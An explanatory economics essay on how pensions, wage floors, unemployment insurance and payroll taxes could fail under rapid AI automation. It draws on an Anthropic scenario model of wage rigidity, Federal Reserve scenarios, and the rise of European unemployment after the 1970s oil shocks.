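# Brittle and flexible institutions under fast AI automation

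## How a public rule can fail when the economy changes quickly

Public institutions are lasting public rules or programmes, such as minimum wages, pension formulas, occupational licences, unemployment insurance and payroll taxes. Lawmakers designed most of them for an economy in which most adults earn wages, pay and output grow slowly together, and workers move between occupations gradually over decades. Rapid automation by artificial intelligence (AI) could disrupt all of these conditions, and some institutions would then function much better than others.

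Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) explain in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that Social Security, the US public pension, links the benefits of new retirees to wages but afterwards raises them only with prices. The faster wages grow relative to prices, the further retirees fall behind workers. Suppose a woman retires on a benefit worth 40 percent of the average wage. If wages grow 1 percent a year faster than prices, her benefit is worth 33 percent of the average wage after twenty years. If wages grow 4 percent a year faster, it is worth 18 percent. She can still buy as much as she could when she retired, but services whose price rises with wages, such as home care, take a growing share of her income.

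An institution is brittle if it works under ordinary change but fails at its purpose or does harm when change is large or fast. It is flexible if it keeps serving its purpose through such change, either because it adjusts automatically or because someone can rewrite it in time. A rule can be brittle under one shock but not another. If AI pushed wages down instead of up, the link to prices would protect people who had already retired, while the link to wages would hurt people about to retire.

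### Jobs, pay and indexation

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, about 60 percent in the United States by the usual measure. In a country with a national income of $100 billion, that means $60 billion in pay and $40 billion for the owners of machines, buildings, software and firms. If automation raises national income to $120 billion and total pay stays at $60 billion, the labour share falls to 50 percent. A government that taxes only wages then has a tax base of 50 percent of national income, down from 60 percent.

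Automation usually proceeds task by task. A claims clerk at an insurer might spend 20 hours a week entering data, 10 checking documents and 10 talking to customers. Software that takes over the data entry halves the human work in each claim. Whether this displaces any clerks depends on the number of claims, where displacement is the loss of a job because its tasks have moved to machines, imports or other workers. If the number stays the same, an office of ten clerks needs only five, and the other five are displaced. If cheaper processing lets the insurer handle twice as many claims, the office still needs all ten.

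Reallocation is the movement of workers from shrinking occupations, firms or places to growing ones. If three of the five displaced clerks find work at a hospital and two are still looking a year later, reallocation has so far made up for three of the five job losses. Over long periods it can transform the labour market. According to the Carnegie Endowment, six in ten people working in 2018 had a kind of job that nobody had in 1940. But that took 78 years, and some people move more easily than others. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, summarise a study by Manning and Aguirre that rated American workers on their exposure to AI and their capacity to adapt. Many of the most exposed workers rated highly on capacity to adapt, but 7.2 million workers, concentrated in clerical and administrative jobs, had high exposure and low capacity.

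Wage rigidity is how slowly pay adjusts to the level at which everyone who wants work at that pay can find it. Suppose 100 clerks earn $25 an hour, and after new software arrives, employers want only 80 at that wage but would keep all 100 at $20. If pay falls to $20 within a month, hardly anyone is out of work for long. If it takes three years, up to 20 clerks are out of work in the meantime. A wage floor (the lowest pay that a law or collective agreement allows) of $22 would keep pay from falling all the way to $20. Clerks who keep their jobs still lose a fifth of their hourly pay if it does fall to $20.

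Indexation automatically raises a benefit, threshold or wage in line with prices, wages or some other measure. If prices rise 2 percent a year and wages rise 5 percent, a monthly benefit of $1,000 grows to about $1,629 after ten years if it is linked to wages, or about $1,219 if it is linked to prices. Without indexation, it stays at $1,000 and buys about a fifth less than it did at the start.

### Three questions to ask of a rule

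Whether a rule will hold up depends largely on which measure it follows, what fast automation would do to that measure, and how soon the rule can change.

The measure may be a number, such as a price index, the average wage or a country's total payroll, or it may be a legal category. For example, a licence law covers anyone who performs certain tasks for the public, and a payroll tax covers people the law counts as employees.

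The average wage and total payroll normally move together, so when the economy changes slowly, it matters little which one the drafters of a rule choose. Automation can move them in opposite directions. Suppose an economy has 100 workers who each earn $50,000, and AI replaces 20 of them while making the other 80 more valuable, so that they now earn $60,000. The average wage rises by 20 percent, but total payroll falls by 4 percent, from $5 million to $4.8 million. A pension scheme that raises benefits with the average wage and collects its money from payrolls then owes each pensioner 20 percent more while taking in less.

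Public rules change fastest when they include an automatic adjustment rule, a provision that alters a tax, benefit or programme when a stated measure moves, without a new vote. An agency with the authority to rewrite a regulation usually takes longer, because it has to draft the change and consult on it. A new law may take years, or never pass.

Automatic rules are vulnerable to flaws in the statistics that trigger them. Coyle and Poquiz, in another study that Agrawal and colleagues summarise, argue that gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of output, misses much of what AI does, including free digital goods and better personalised services. Ordinary survey revisions can also shift a statistic enough to trigger a rule. Tabarrok (2026) recounts in *AI and Employment* that the US Census Bureau had been asking businesses whether they used AI to produce goods and services, and about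 10 percent said yes by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau broadened the question to cover any business function, and the figure rose to about 18 percent. A retraining grant set to start at 15 percent would have begun paying out because the wording changed.

### Four kinds of failure

A rule can put people out of work if it keeps pay from falling when the value of their work drops. If the minimum wage is $15 an hour and software can do an hour of a worker's job for $12, the employer has a reason to buy the software, and might not have one if the wage could be lower.

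*A fund runs out of money* when its income depends on something that is shrinking and its payments depend on something that is not, as in the pension scheme with 80 workers. The problem is worse for unemployment insurance, because a layoff removes a contributor and adds a claimant on the same day.

*A benefit falls behind living standards.* The payments arrive on time and the accounts may look excellent, so this failure is easy to miss.

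*People go around the rule.* A 15 percent payroll tax adds $7,500 to the cost of a $50,000 employee and nothing to the cost of a software subscription or, in many tax systems, a contractor. The tax remains in force, but employers shift work to the software and contractors it doesn't cover.

Preventing one failure can cause another. Dynan and colleagues estimate that if AI raised annual growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) by half a percentage point, US federal debt would be lower by 39 percent of GDP after thirty years. But 30 of those 39 points would come from spending that fails to keep up with the economy, partly because price-linked pensions would lag behind incomes and fewer people would be poor enough to qualify for aid. Dynan and colleagues doubt that politicians would let this continue for three decades, and they say the improvement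 may be "at least partly illusory". Over the past sixty years, neither federal revenue nor spending on benefit programmes outside Social Security and the major health schemes has shown a trend relative to GDP.

### Why speed matters apart from size

A hypothetical occupation of 100,000 people has to shrink by 30 percent. In a normal year, 3,000 workers retire and 3,000 newcomers replace them. Employers lay people off only when retirements and a hiring freeze are not enough.

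| | Decline over 3 years | Decline over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that must go each year | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Retirements over the whole period | 9,000 | 45,000 |
| Newcomers hired over the whole period | 0 | 15,000 |
| Layoffs | 21,000 | 0 |

Both columns end with 70,000 workers. If the change takes fifteen years, the whole burden falls on 30,000 young people who would have joined the occupation and instead train for something else, most of them before spending years learning the trade. If it takes three years, employers stop hiring altogether and still have to dismiss 21,000 people, many of whom have mortgages and skills that fit no other job.

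Retirements alone can absorb the decline if it takes ten years or longer. For a shorter period of T years, layoffs come to 30,000 minus 3,000 × T, so a five-year decline means 15,000 and a one-year decline 27,000. If another 2,000 people a year left voluntarily for other occupations, the three-year decline would need 15,000 layoffs instead of 21,000. But those occupations would need vacancies, and AI may well shrink several neighbouring ones at the same time.

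Dynan and colleagues apply the same argument about retirement and new entrants to the whole economy, and say that the pace of disruption "would matter crucially". A fast decline also puts more strain on the rules. At an assumed $15,000 per claim, 7,000 layoffs a year would cost an unemployment fund $105 million annually for three years, whereas the fifteen-year decline would cost it nothing. If a legislature took four years to pass a retraining law and set up the courses, it would finish after the three-year decline had ended. People laid off in the past have often earned less for a long time afterward.

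Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, warned that "job displacement may precede job creation", according to The Standard's *Feds Cook says AI triggering big changes*. She added that the Fed might not be able to counter the resulting unemployment with lower interest rates.

### Where things stood in late 2026

The share of American businesses using AI rose from 17.3 percent in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6 percent by early October 2026, according to Census data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated from the same survey that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI by October, compared with 23.8 percent of those with 20 to 49.

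Other measures of adoption are higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payment records and reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

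The technology has advanced quickly by comparison. Agrawal and colleagues note that economists who compiled an earlier volume on AI in 2019 were mostly writing about narrow systems that made predictions. Since then, general-purpose language models and agents that can stand in for people in many professions have arrived. Leading laboratories and researchers now expect AI to match or exceed human ability in virtually all cognitive work within about a decade, and some company leaders say less than five years. One chapter in the newer volume suggests that the economy lags because managers are slow to redesign workflows around a sudden supply of expertise. Another identifies physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption as bottlenecks. If many firms overcome these obstacles around the same time, jobs could be affected sooner than today's adoption figures suggest.

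So far that effect is small. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had changed their total employment over the previous six months. According to Tabarrok, 95.7 percent reported no change, 2.3 percent an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease, much the same as two years earlier. Nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had likewise seen no effect on employment over three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7 percent over the next three years. That would be 700 jobs in the invented occupation, or about three months of retirements. But an average of 0.7 percent could mean a 7 percent cut at one firm in ten and none at the rest, and these surveys predate most of 2026's advances in AI.

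Newcomers may be affected first. Cook pointed to changes in computer coding and to the trouble some people have finding entry-level jobs. In Axios' *Fed governor Barr* (2026), Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, described businesses as holding off on hiring while they work out what AI can do. Newsquawk's *fed chair warsh says if we get policy right and we will* summarised remarks by the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, that unemployment was low and layoffs relatively few. Weak entry-level hiring with few layoffs fits the fifteen-year decline, but it could also fit the first months of a three-year decline, so the present data cannot settle which one is under way.

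The Fed is planning for several outcomes. On 16 November 2026, in *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh* (2026), Warsh described three that its staff had begun to model. He called AI "super intelligence", a term that, as Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, explains, a presidential order requires federal agencies to use. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) quotes him at length:

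- In a shared boom, productivity rises, workers and owners of capital both gain, and the country stays close to full employment.
- In a boom with displacement, growth is again above its long-run average, but automation and frictions in the labour market push unemployment above the level consistent with full employment.
- In a disappointment, returns on AI investment fall short, share prices drop and unemployment rises. The economy recovers in time, without the productivity gains.

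Warsh called these "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts". Each would test public rules differently. In a shared boom, benefits linked to prices would fall behind incomes. Displacement would strain funds that are financed from wages. A disappointment would look more like an ordinary recession, and would leave a government short of money if it had already spent the gains it expected from AI.

Dynan and colleagues quantify a similar range of outcomes for the next thirty years. They compare these outcomes with Congressional Budget Office projections, which already assume that AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the coming decade.

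| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fewer workers | Who receives the extra income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains for all | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income |
| Rising inequality | 0.5 points | None | Workers and owners in the richest fifth |
| Jobs lost, new jobs emerge | 0.5 points | 2 percent | Workers and owners in the richest fifth |
| Major permanent job loss | 1 point | 6 percent | Owners of capital in the richest fifth |

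Even the harshest of these is slow. A loss of 6 percent spread evenly over thirty years is 0.2 percent of workers a year, while 3 percent of workers in the invented occupation retire each year. Dynan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a moderate pace and that faster job losses would be more disruptive.

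## A model of who pays when wages are slow to fall

Dynan and colleagues spread the job losses in their scenarios over thirty years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the economics team at the AI developer Anthropic, models much larger losses in less than four years. Its model of the US economy runs month by month to the start of 2030. The paper compares each scenario with a no-AI path, on which GDP grows 2 percent a year and unemployment is 3.8 percent.

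In the most extreme scenario, AI takes over almost half of office and professional work. These workers lose heavily whether their pay falls quickly or slowly. If it falls at once, nearly all of them keep their jobs but earn much less. If it falls very slowly, about a quarter of them are out of work, while those who keep their jobs lose nothing.

### How the model works

The model divides occupations into two groups. The cognitive group consists of management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62.4 percent of American workers. The other group contains all remaining occupations, such as construction, cleaning, driving and repair. AI can take over tasks only in the cognitive group, and before it arrives everyone earns the same wage. The division is crude because it counts healthcare practitioners, who include registered nurses in the official classification, as cognitive workers,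 although the authors mention nursing as a job that a displaced software engineer might move into.

The model calculates the share of work AI does by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect by the share of occasions on which people use it for those tasks. For mid-2026, the model uses 14 percent and 10 percent, so AI was doing about 1.4 percent of the work. If AI could affect half of all tasks by 2030 and people used it for them 60 percent of the time, it would do 30 percent. AI does some of this work alone and helps a person with the rest.

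A displaced cognitive worker can look for a job in either group, but she is less likely to find one outside her own. In normal times, the model treats an hour of searching in the other group as 17 percent as effective as an hour in her own. This figure comes from survey data for 2010 to 2019, when 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job found it in the other group. That share was 28 percent for sales and office workers but 10 percent for managers and professionals. Licence requirements are one reason such moves can be slow. The two harsher scenarios lower the 17 percent to 8 and 4 percent, partly because so many people would be searching at once for jobs that did not exist yet.

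Finally, the model includes wage rigidity. Once AI has taken over some of their tasks, cognitive workers' pay falls only gradually towards the market-clearing wage, at which employers would keep all of them. A rigidity parameter between 0 and 1 sets how much of the gap between actual pay and that wage remains after each year. If the gap is 40 percent and rigidity is 0.5, the gap shrinks to 20 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 5 percent after three. If rigidity is 0.9, about 29 percent remains after three years:

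40 × 0.5³ = 5

40 × 0.9³ ≈ 29

(The model applies the rule to logarithms of wages, which changes these figures slightly.) The market-clearing wage also keeps moving as AI improves, so pay may never catch up with it.

While pay is above the market-clearing wage, employers leave posts empty when people quit, and lay off any remaining surplus workers. In normal times, 0.63 percent of cognitive workers quit each month. Just over half of those quits depend on how easy it is to find another job, so when prospects are poor, fewer people quit and employers lay off more.

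### Three scenarios for 2030

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI performs | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with the no-AI path | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive pay, compared with the no-AI path | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
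| Other workers' pay, compared with the no-AI path | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The modest scenario is equivalent to ten extra months of ordinary growth. In the substantial scenario, most people who have to change occupation manage to do so. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which presents the model to the public, by 2030 2.5 percent of all workers have left cognitive jobs and 1.8 percent have moved into other occupations.

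The extreme scenario overwhelms this process. Cognitive employment falls by 21.5 percent from its mid-2026 level. NPR's *A new Anthropic model* (2026) reports that nearly 14 percent of all workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones. Overall unemployment in the scenario is 11.9 percent, above the annual peak of just under 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis.

Other workers gain because their work complements what AI does. If AI makes building designs and permits cheaper, for example, more projects go ahead and each still needs builders. Since few office workers can become builders quickly, builders' pay rises.

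Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but in August 2026 they surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it and how long displaced workers would take to find new jobs. When they ran the answers through the model, the median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path and 4.6 percent of cognitive workers unemployed. About one in ten respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so the small employment effects that businesses reported up to 2026 are compatible with any of them.

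### Lower pay or fewer jobs

The authors then ran the extreme scenario again with different values for wage rigidity.

| Rigidity | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for half the gap to close | None | 1 year | 2.4 years | About 7 years |
| GDP, compared with the no-AI path | +36.6% | +32.4% | +30.5% | +29.2% |
| Cognitive pay, compared with the no-AI path | −42.2% | −11.5% | −2.9% | +2.8% |
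| Other workers' pay, compared with the no-AI path | +70.1% | +33.6% | +25.8% | +21.1% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.6% | 17.9% | 21.7% | 24.0% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.1% | 11.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |

Consider 100 cognitive workers who would each have earned $80,000 in 2030 without AI. If pay is fully flexible, 97 of them have jobs and earn about $46,000. If rigidity is 0.9, 76 have jobs and earn about $82,000, and the other 24 earn nothing. Pay can end up above the no-AI path because rigidity slows its fall relative to the wage everyone would earn if workers could change occupation freely, and that wage rises as AI makes the economy richer.

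Flexible pay has to fall so far because employers do not respond much to cheaper labour. In the model, cognitive employment as a fraction of its no-AI level is approximately

(work left for people) × (GDP) × (cognitive pay)^(−0.5)

where GDP and pay are multiples of their no-AI levels. Automation in the extreme scenario leaves about 55 percent of cognitive work for people. With fully flexible pay, employment is 0.55 × 1.366 × 0.578^(−0.5), or about 0.99. With rigidity of 0.9, it is 0.55 × 1.292 × 1.028^(−0.5), or about 0.70.

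The exponent of −0.5 means that a 10 percent pay cut raises the number of workers employers want by only about 5 percent, so flexible pay saves jobs but reduces cognitive workers' total earnings. Compared with the no-AI path, those earnings are roughly 43 percent lower if pay is fully flexible, 31 percent lower at a rigidity of 0.5 and roughly 27 percent lower at 0.9. Wages that fall slowly therefore preserve some of the group's income, but they concentrate the loss on people without jobs, hold back other workers' pay and leave GDP about 5 percent smaller than flexible wages would. This comparison depends on how easily one task can substitute for another, which is set to 0.5 in the model. Published estimates fall both below and above one. Above one, a pay cut would create enough jobs to raise the group's total earnings for a given level of output.

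Flexible pay also does little to move people into growing occupations. Cognitive employment falls by just 1.3 percent, even though other workers end up earning almost three times as much. Workers in the model change groups only after a spell of unemployment, and they decide whether to quit based on their chance of finding a job, regardless of what it pays. Real workers would probably respond to a pay gap that large, so the model probably exaggerates how far pay in the two groups would diverge.

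Rigidity matters much less in the substantial scenario than in the extreme one. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 increases cognitive unemployment from 4.5 to 5.4 percent and moves pay from 0.3 percent below the no-AI path to 1.4 percent above it. In the extreme scenario, the same change adds six percentage points to unemployment. An institution that holds up pay could therefore seem harmless for years and prove brittle only when AI advanced quickly. But the parameter combines custom, contracts and law in a single number, so the test cannot isolate the effect of a minimum wage or a collective agreement.

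### Compensating cognitive workers

Changing how quickly pay falls does not bring back the work that AI has taken over. To keep cognitive workers' income where it would be without AI, someone else would have to pay them.

On the no-AI path, total pay is 60 percent of GDP and cognitive workers receive 62.4 percent of it, or about 37 percent of GDP. In the extreme scenario they lose 31 percent of that, or 11.6 percent of no-AI GDP. GDP in this scenario is a third larger than on the no-AI path, so the loss is about 9 percent of actual GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security plus Medicare, its health programme for older people. Anthropic puts GDP in this scenario at $44.4 trillion, so the transfer would cost about $4 trillion a year.

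The economy could afford this, since the extra output is almost three times the loss. Nearly all of that output goes to owners of capital, because workers receive 45 percent of the income in an economy a third larger, which leaves total pay about where it would have been without AI.

By the same arithmetic, the transfer would be about 12 percent of GDP if pay were fully flexible and about 8 percent at a rigidity of 0.9. With fully flexible pay, almost every cognitive worker would need money, but most would still have jobs, so unemployment benefits would not reach them. With very rigid pay, most of the transfer would go to people out of work.

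Korinek and colleagues observe that no transfer on this scale has ever followed a technological change. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, thinks their view of the adjustment is too pessimistic. He points to retirement and new entrants, which have little effect in the model because newcomers join the two groups in proportion to the groups' current sizes. Tabarrok accepts that these would not help much by 2030. At the invented occupation's retirement rate of 3 percent a year, retirements would cover about half of a 21.5 percent fall in employment after three and a half years, and all of it after ten.

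Tabarrok also suggests shifting taxes from wages to consumption, which would reduce the payments that workers need. As evidence that governments can find large sums quickly, he cites US unemployment benefits, which reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain's compensation of slaveowners after abolition, at roughly 5 percent. But cognitive workers would need 9 percent of GDP every year for as long as their losses lasted. The unemployment benefits were little more than a quarter of that, and the compensation was a one-time settlement.

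### If machines are scarce

Automation needs chips, data centres and power, and their owners can charge more if firms are slow to build them. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital rises by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the price of renting it. This is half of a published long-run estimate, but a larger increase than five years of saving at historical rates would supply. They justify this assumption on the grounds that computing equipment takes only a year or two to build and that investors around the world finance it.

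The result for average pay depends heavily on this number. These are the outcomes of the extreme scenario when capital responds more or less strongly:

| Rise in capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | 1% | 3% | 6% | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with the no-AI path | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
| Average pay, compared with the no-AI path | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
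| Yearly return to capital after depreciation | 10.3% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |

Korinek and Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe the same mechanism as a race between automation and capital accumulation. If automation gets too far ahead, wages can fall even before machines can do every task.

Workers are in a particularly bad position if AI replaces many of them but does their work only slightly more cheaply. Korinek and colleagues tested a case that combines the AI of the substantial scenario with the high rate of automation and slow re-employment of the extreme scenario, and assumes no new tasks and scarce capital. GDP is 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, but total pay is lower by 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP. Holding cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would take 84 percent of the extra output. Although the disruption is smaller than in the extreme scenario, a government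 would find it much harder to compensate workers, because AI would have created so little new wealth to share.

### How much to trust the results

Economists don't agree on a value for wage rigidity. For people who stay in their jobs, the evidence suggests about 0.9, since employers usually reset basic pay about once a year and seldom cut it in dollar terms. Pay for new hires is far more flexible and follows productivity almost one for one. Displaced workers who find new jobs typically earn 10 to 20 percent less than before. The model uses 0.5 because AI would be a large, visible and permanent shock, and pay has adjusted in other large shocks. Many employers cut pay in 2009 and 2020, and between 2021 and 2023 prices rose several percent more than wages.

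If prices rise 2 percent a year, and wages without AI would rise 1.67 percent faster than prices, frozen pay falls behind the no-AI path by about 3.6 percent a year. It would be 11.5 percent behind after almost three and a half years and 42 percent behind after about fifteen. Employers could therefore reach the pay level in the main version of the extreme scenario by 2030 without cutting anyone's pay in dollars, if they stopped giving raises immediately, but full flexibility would require very large cuts in dollar pay.

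Eighteen economists commented on a draft of the paper. Several said that AI might raise the return to capital, and several said that pay in the most affected occupations might diverge from pay elsewhere. The model now includes both effects. Anthropic acknowledges that other criticisms remain open and plans to address many of them in later versions.

The model does not follow individual workers. Anyone who moves to the other group immediately earns the full wage there, with no penalty for lost experience. A laid-off analyst who becomes a builder in the extreme scenario would therefore get a large raise. But studies of displaced workers find that those who change occupation lose the most, so the model probably understates their losses.

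In the model, occupations exposed to AI must shrink, because demand for a task grows less than proportionally as the task becomes cheaper. Some reviewers questioned whether these occupations would shrink at all. If demand grew faster, cognitive employment could hold steady or rise, as it did at the insurer that handled twice as many claims.

The reviewers also disagreed about the range of scenarios. Some regarded the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. More than one argued that the model might underestimate how much AI will speed up technological progress. In the extreme scenario, AI's contribution to research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because research still depends on physical tasks. The paper says the true effect is probably larger, since its model leaves out some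 of the ways in which research and automation reinforce each other. The model also leaves out rapid advances in robotics, which would threaten the occupations that displaced office workers are expected to move into.

The model also leaves out government policy, business cycles and financial crises, so no benefit, tax cut or retraining programme softens the losses, and no recession makes them worse. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* points out that, in reality, people who lose their jobs to AI would spend less, which could cause layoffs at businesses that AI had not affected directly.

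### How falling pay can deepen a slump

Pay cuts can also reduce spending, especially if households are in debt. A household that takes home $5,000 a month and pays $1,500 on its mortgage has $3,500 left. If its pay falls by 20 percent, the mortgage payment stays the same and it has $2,500 left, or 29 percent less. Shops and restaurants then lose customers and need fewer staff.

If wages fall across much of the economy, businesses may lower their prices too. Each dollar of debt then becomes harder to repay. Lenders gain, but they usually raise their spending by less than borrowers cut theirs. A central bank would normally respond by lowering interest rates to encourage spending, but it cannot lower them far below zero.

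In *Debt, Deleveraging, and the Liquidity Trap* (2012), Eggertsson and Krugman model such slumps, in which heavily indebted people suddenly have to pay down what they owe. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Krugman and Eggertsson on why more spending may make sense* (2011), they warn that in these conditions "increased productivity can reduce output, and flexible wages increase unemployment". Rapid automation could bring both higher productivity and falling pay.

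Rigid wages are not necessarily better, because layoffs reduce spending, as wage cuts do. A household that loses its whole income may default on its mortgage, while one that takes a 20 percent pay cut may keep paying. The outcome also depends on how much other workers and owners of capital spend out of their gains.

Flexible pay destabilises an economy only under certain conditions. Bhattarai, Eggertsson and Schoenle (2018), in *Is increased price flexibility stabilizing?*, found that more flexible prices make output swing more after a change in demand if the central bank responds weakly to inflation. Kobielarz and Spallek found that rigid wages steady the economy only when four conditions hold together: a fixed exchange rate, slow-moving prices, limits on borrowing and a preference for home-produced goods. The United States does not have a fixed exchange rate, so by their account flexible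 wages should still help stabilise it. Flexible wages are riskier for a country that has given up control of its interest rates.

An AI boom would probably also leave the Federal Reserve room to cut interest rates in a slump. In the extreme scenario, the return to capital rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent and firms invest heavily, so rates would probably be well above zero. Several reviewers noted that the model omits the extra demand from building data centres, which would support spending for a time. A slump would be more likely if AI had already pushed down pay and the investment boom then ended. Households would still owe their old debts, and construction firms would be laying off workers just as displaced office workers were looking for construction jobs.

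## Europe after 1973, when similar shocks met different labour laws

In 1979, only two of the 20 most developed countries, Ireland and Portugal, had unemployment above 8 percent. By 1983, eleven of them did, and Ireland's rate had reached 14.9 percent. According to Howell, Baker and colleagues (2006), in *Are Protective Labor Market Institutions Really at the Root of Unemployment?*, the median unemployment rate in 19 such countries rose from 1.9 percent in the late 1960s to 8.8 percent in the early 1990s.

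Oil prices jumped twice in the 1970s and productivity growth slowed, but many workers still expected the raises they were used to. If productivity growth drops from 4 to 2 percent a year while pay keeps rising by 4 percent, labour costs about 10 percent more relative to what it produces after five years. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, AI opens a similar gap for cognitive workers.

Ljungqvist and Sargent (1997), in *The European Unemployment Dilemma*, collected these figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries:

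| | Unemployment, 1974–79 | 1980–89 | 1995 | Share of the unemployed out of work for a year or more, 1979 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4.5% | 9.0% | 11.6% | 30% | 44% |
| Germany | 3.2% | 5.9% | 9.4% | 20% | 49% |
| Netherlands | 4.9% | 9.7% | 7.1% | 27% | 50% |
| Spain | 5.2% | 17.5% | 22.9% | 28% | 59% |
| Sweden | 1.9% | 2.5% | 7.7% | 7% | 7% |
| United Kingdom | 5.0% | 10.0% | 8.2% | 25% | 41% |
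| United States | 6.7% | 7.2% | 5.6% | 4% | 6% |

The German figures include the former East Germany only in 1995. The United States began with more unemployment than any of the European countries in the table and ended with less. Sweden, which had generous benefits, kept unemployment very low until the 1990s. In most of the other European countries, people who lost their jobs increasingly stayed out of work for years.

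### A shock multiplied by an institution

The oil shocks and the productivity slowdown hit almost every rich country, so they cannot by themselves explain why unemployment ended up at 23 percent in Spain and 6 percent in the United States. Differences in labour law could account for the gap, but many European laws were already in force in the 1960s, when unemployment was very low. Blanchard and Wolfers (1999), in *The Role of Shocks and Institutions in the Rise of European Unemployment*, proposed that the combination was to blame, because a shock of a given size does more harm, and more lasting harm, under some institutions than under others.

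They tested this idea on 20 OECD countries from 1960 to 1996, divided into eight periods of about five years. The simpler version of their equation is

unemployment = (the country's usual level) + (common shock) × (1 + b₁ × institution₁ + b₂ × institution₂ + …)

The common shock is whatever pushed unemployment up or down everywhere in a given period. The model measures each institution by its distance from the average, so a country with average institutions has a multiplier of 1, meaning the shock has its normal effect there.

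In *European Unemployment Revisited*, Bertola (2016) reproduced the estimates from the original data. Each extra year of unemployment benefits adds 0.21 to the multiplier. Each extra percentage point in the replacement rate (the benefit as a percentage of the earnings it replaces) adds 0.02. Stricter dismissal rules and higher taxes on labour also worsen the effects of shocks, while coordination between unions and employers in setting pay reduces them.

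Suppose a shock adds 6 percentage points to unemployment in an average country. In a country where benefits last a year longer than average and replace 10 percentage points more of a worker's pay, the effect is multiplied by 1 + 0.21 + 0.20, or 1.41, and unemployment rises by 8.5 points. If benefits are a year shorter and 10 points lower than average, the effect is multiplied by 0.59 and unemployment rises by 3.5 points.

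Blanchard and Wolfers also tried an equation that replaced the common shock with three measured ones: slower growth in total factor productivity, higher real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation), and a shift in employers' demand for labour. In Bertola's reproduction, a one-percentage-point slowdown in productivity growth raises unemployment by 0.72 points in a country with average institutions, and a one-point rise in real interest rates adds 0.47 points. The three shocks and each country's usual unemployment level account for 66 percent of the variation in unemployment, and adding the institutions raises this to 91 percent.

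Blanchard and Wolfers suggest that institutions affect unemployment through wage bargaining. People who lost their jobs last month compete for vacancies, which helps keep pay down. Someone who has been out of work for three years may have stopped looking, or employers may ignore her applications, so people with jobs can bargain without worrying that she will replace them. Unemployment can then stay high long after the original shock has passed, because nothing pushes wages down.

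### Why a harmless benefit can become harmful

Ljungqvist and Sargent blame the incentives of people looking for work. In their model, workers build up skill on the job and lose it twice as fast when unemployed. Skill ranges from 1 to 2, and a worker who keeps her job takes nearly eight years on average to go from the lowest level to the highest. Her pay is her skill multiplied by a wage rate between 0 and 1, which varies from job to job. A worker loses her job to a layoff about once every four years.

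Ljungqvist and Sargent compare two model economies that are identical except that one has unemployment benefits funded by an income tax and the other has no benefits or taxes. In the economy with benefits, a laid-off worker receives roughly 70 percent of her last earnings for as long as she is out of work. She loses the benefit only if she turns down a job that pays at least that much. She chooses how hard to search and the lowest offer she will accept.

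In calm times, workers don't lose skills immediately when they are laid off. A machinist who earned $1,000 a week gets $700 in benefits, but she can still find jobs that pay $900 or $1,000, and she soon takes one. Unemployment is 6.95 percent with benefits and 6.28 percent without them, and the average spell lasts 13.3 weeks instead of 11.8.

In turbulent times, her kind of machining may be disappearing. If she loses 40 percent of her skill when she loses her job, work that used to pay her $1,000 a week now pays $600. She would get $100 a week more on benefits, and because the job pays less than 70 percent of her old wage, she can refuse it and keep her benefits. She might accept an exceptionally good offer, since her skill and pay would grow again, but such offers are rare, so she doesn't search very hard.

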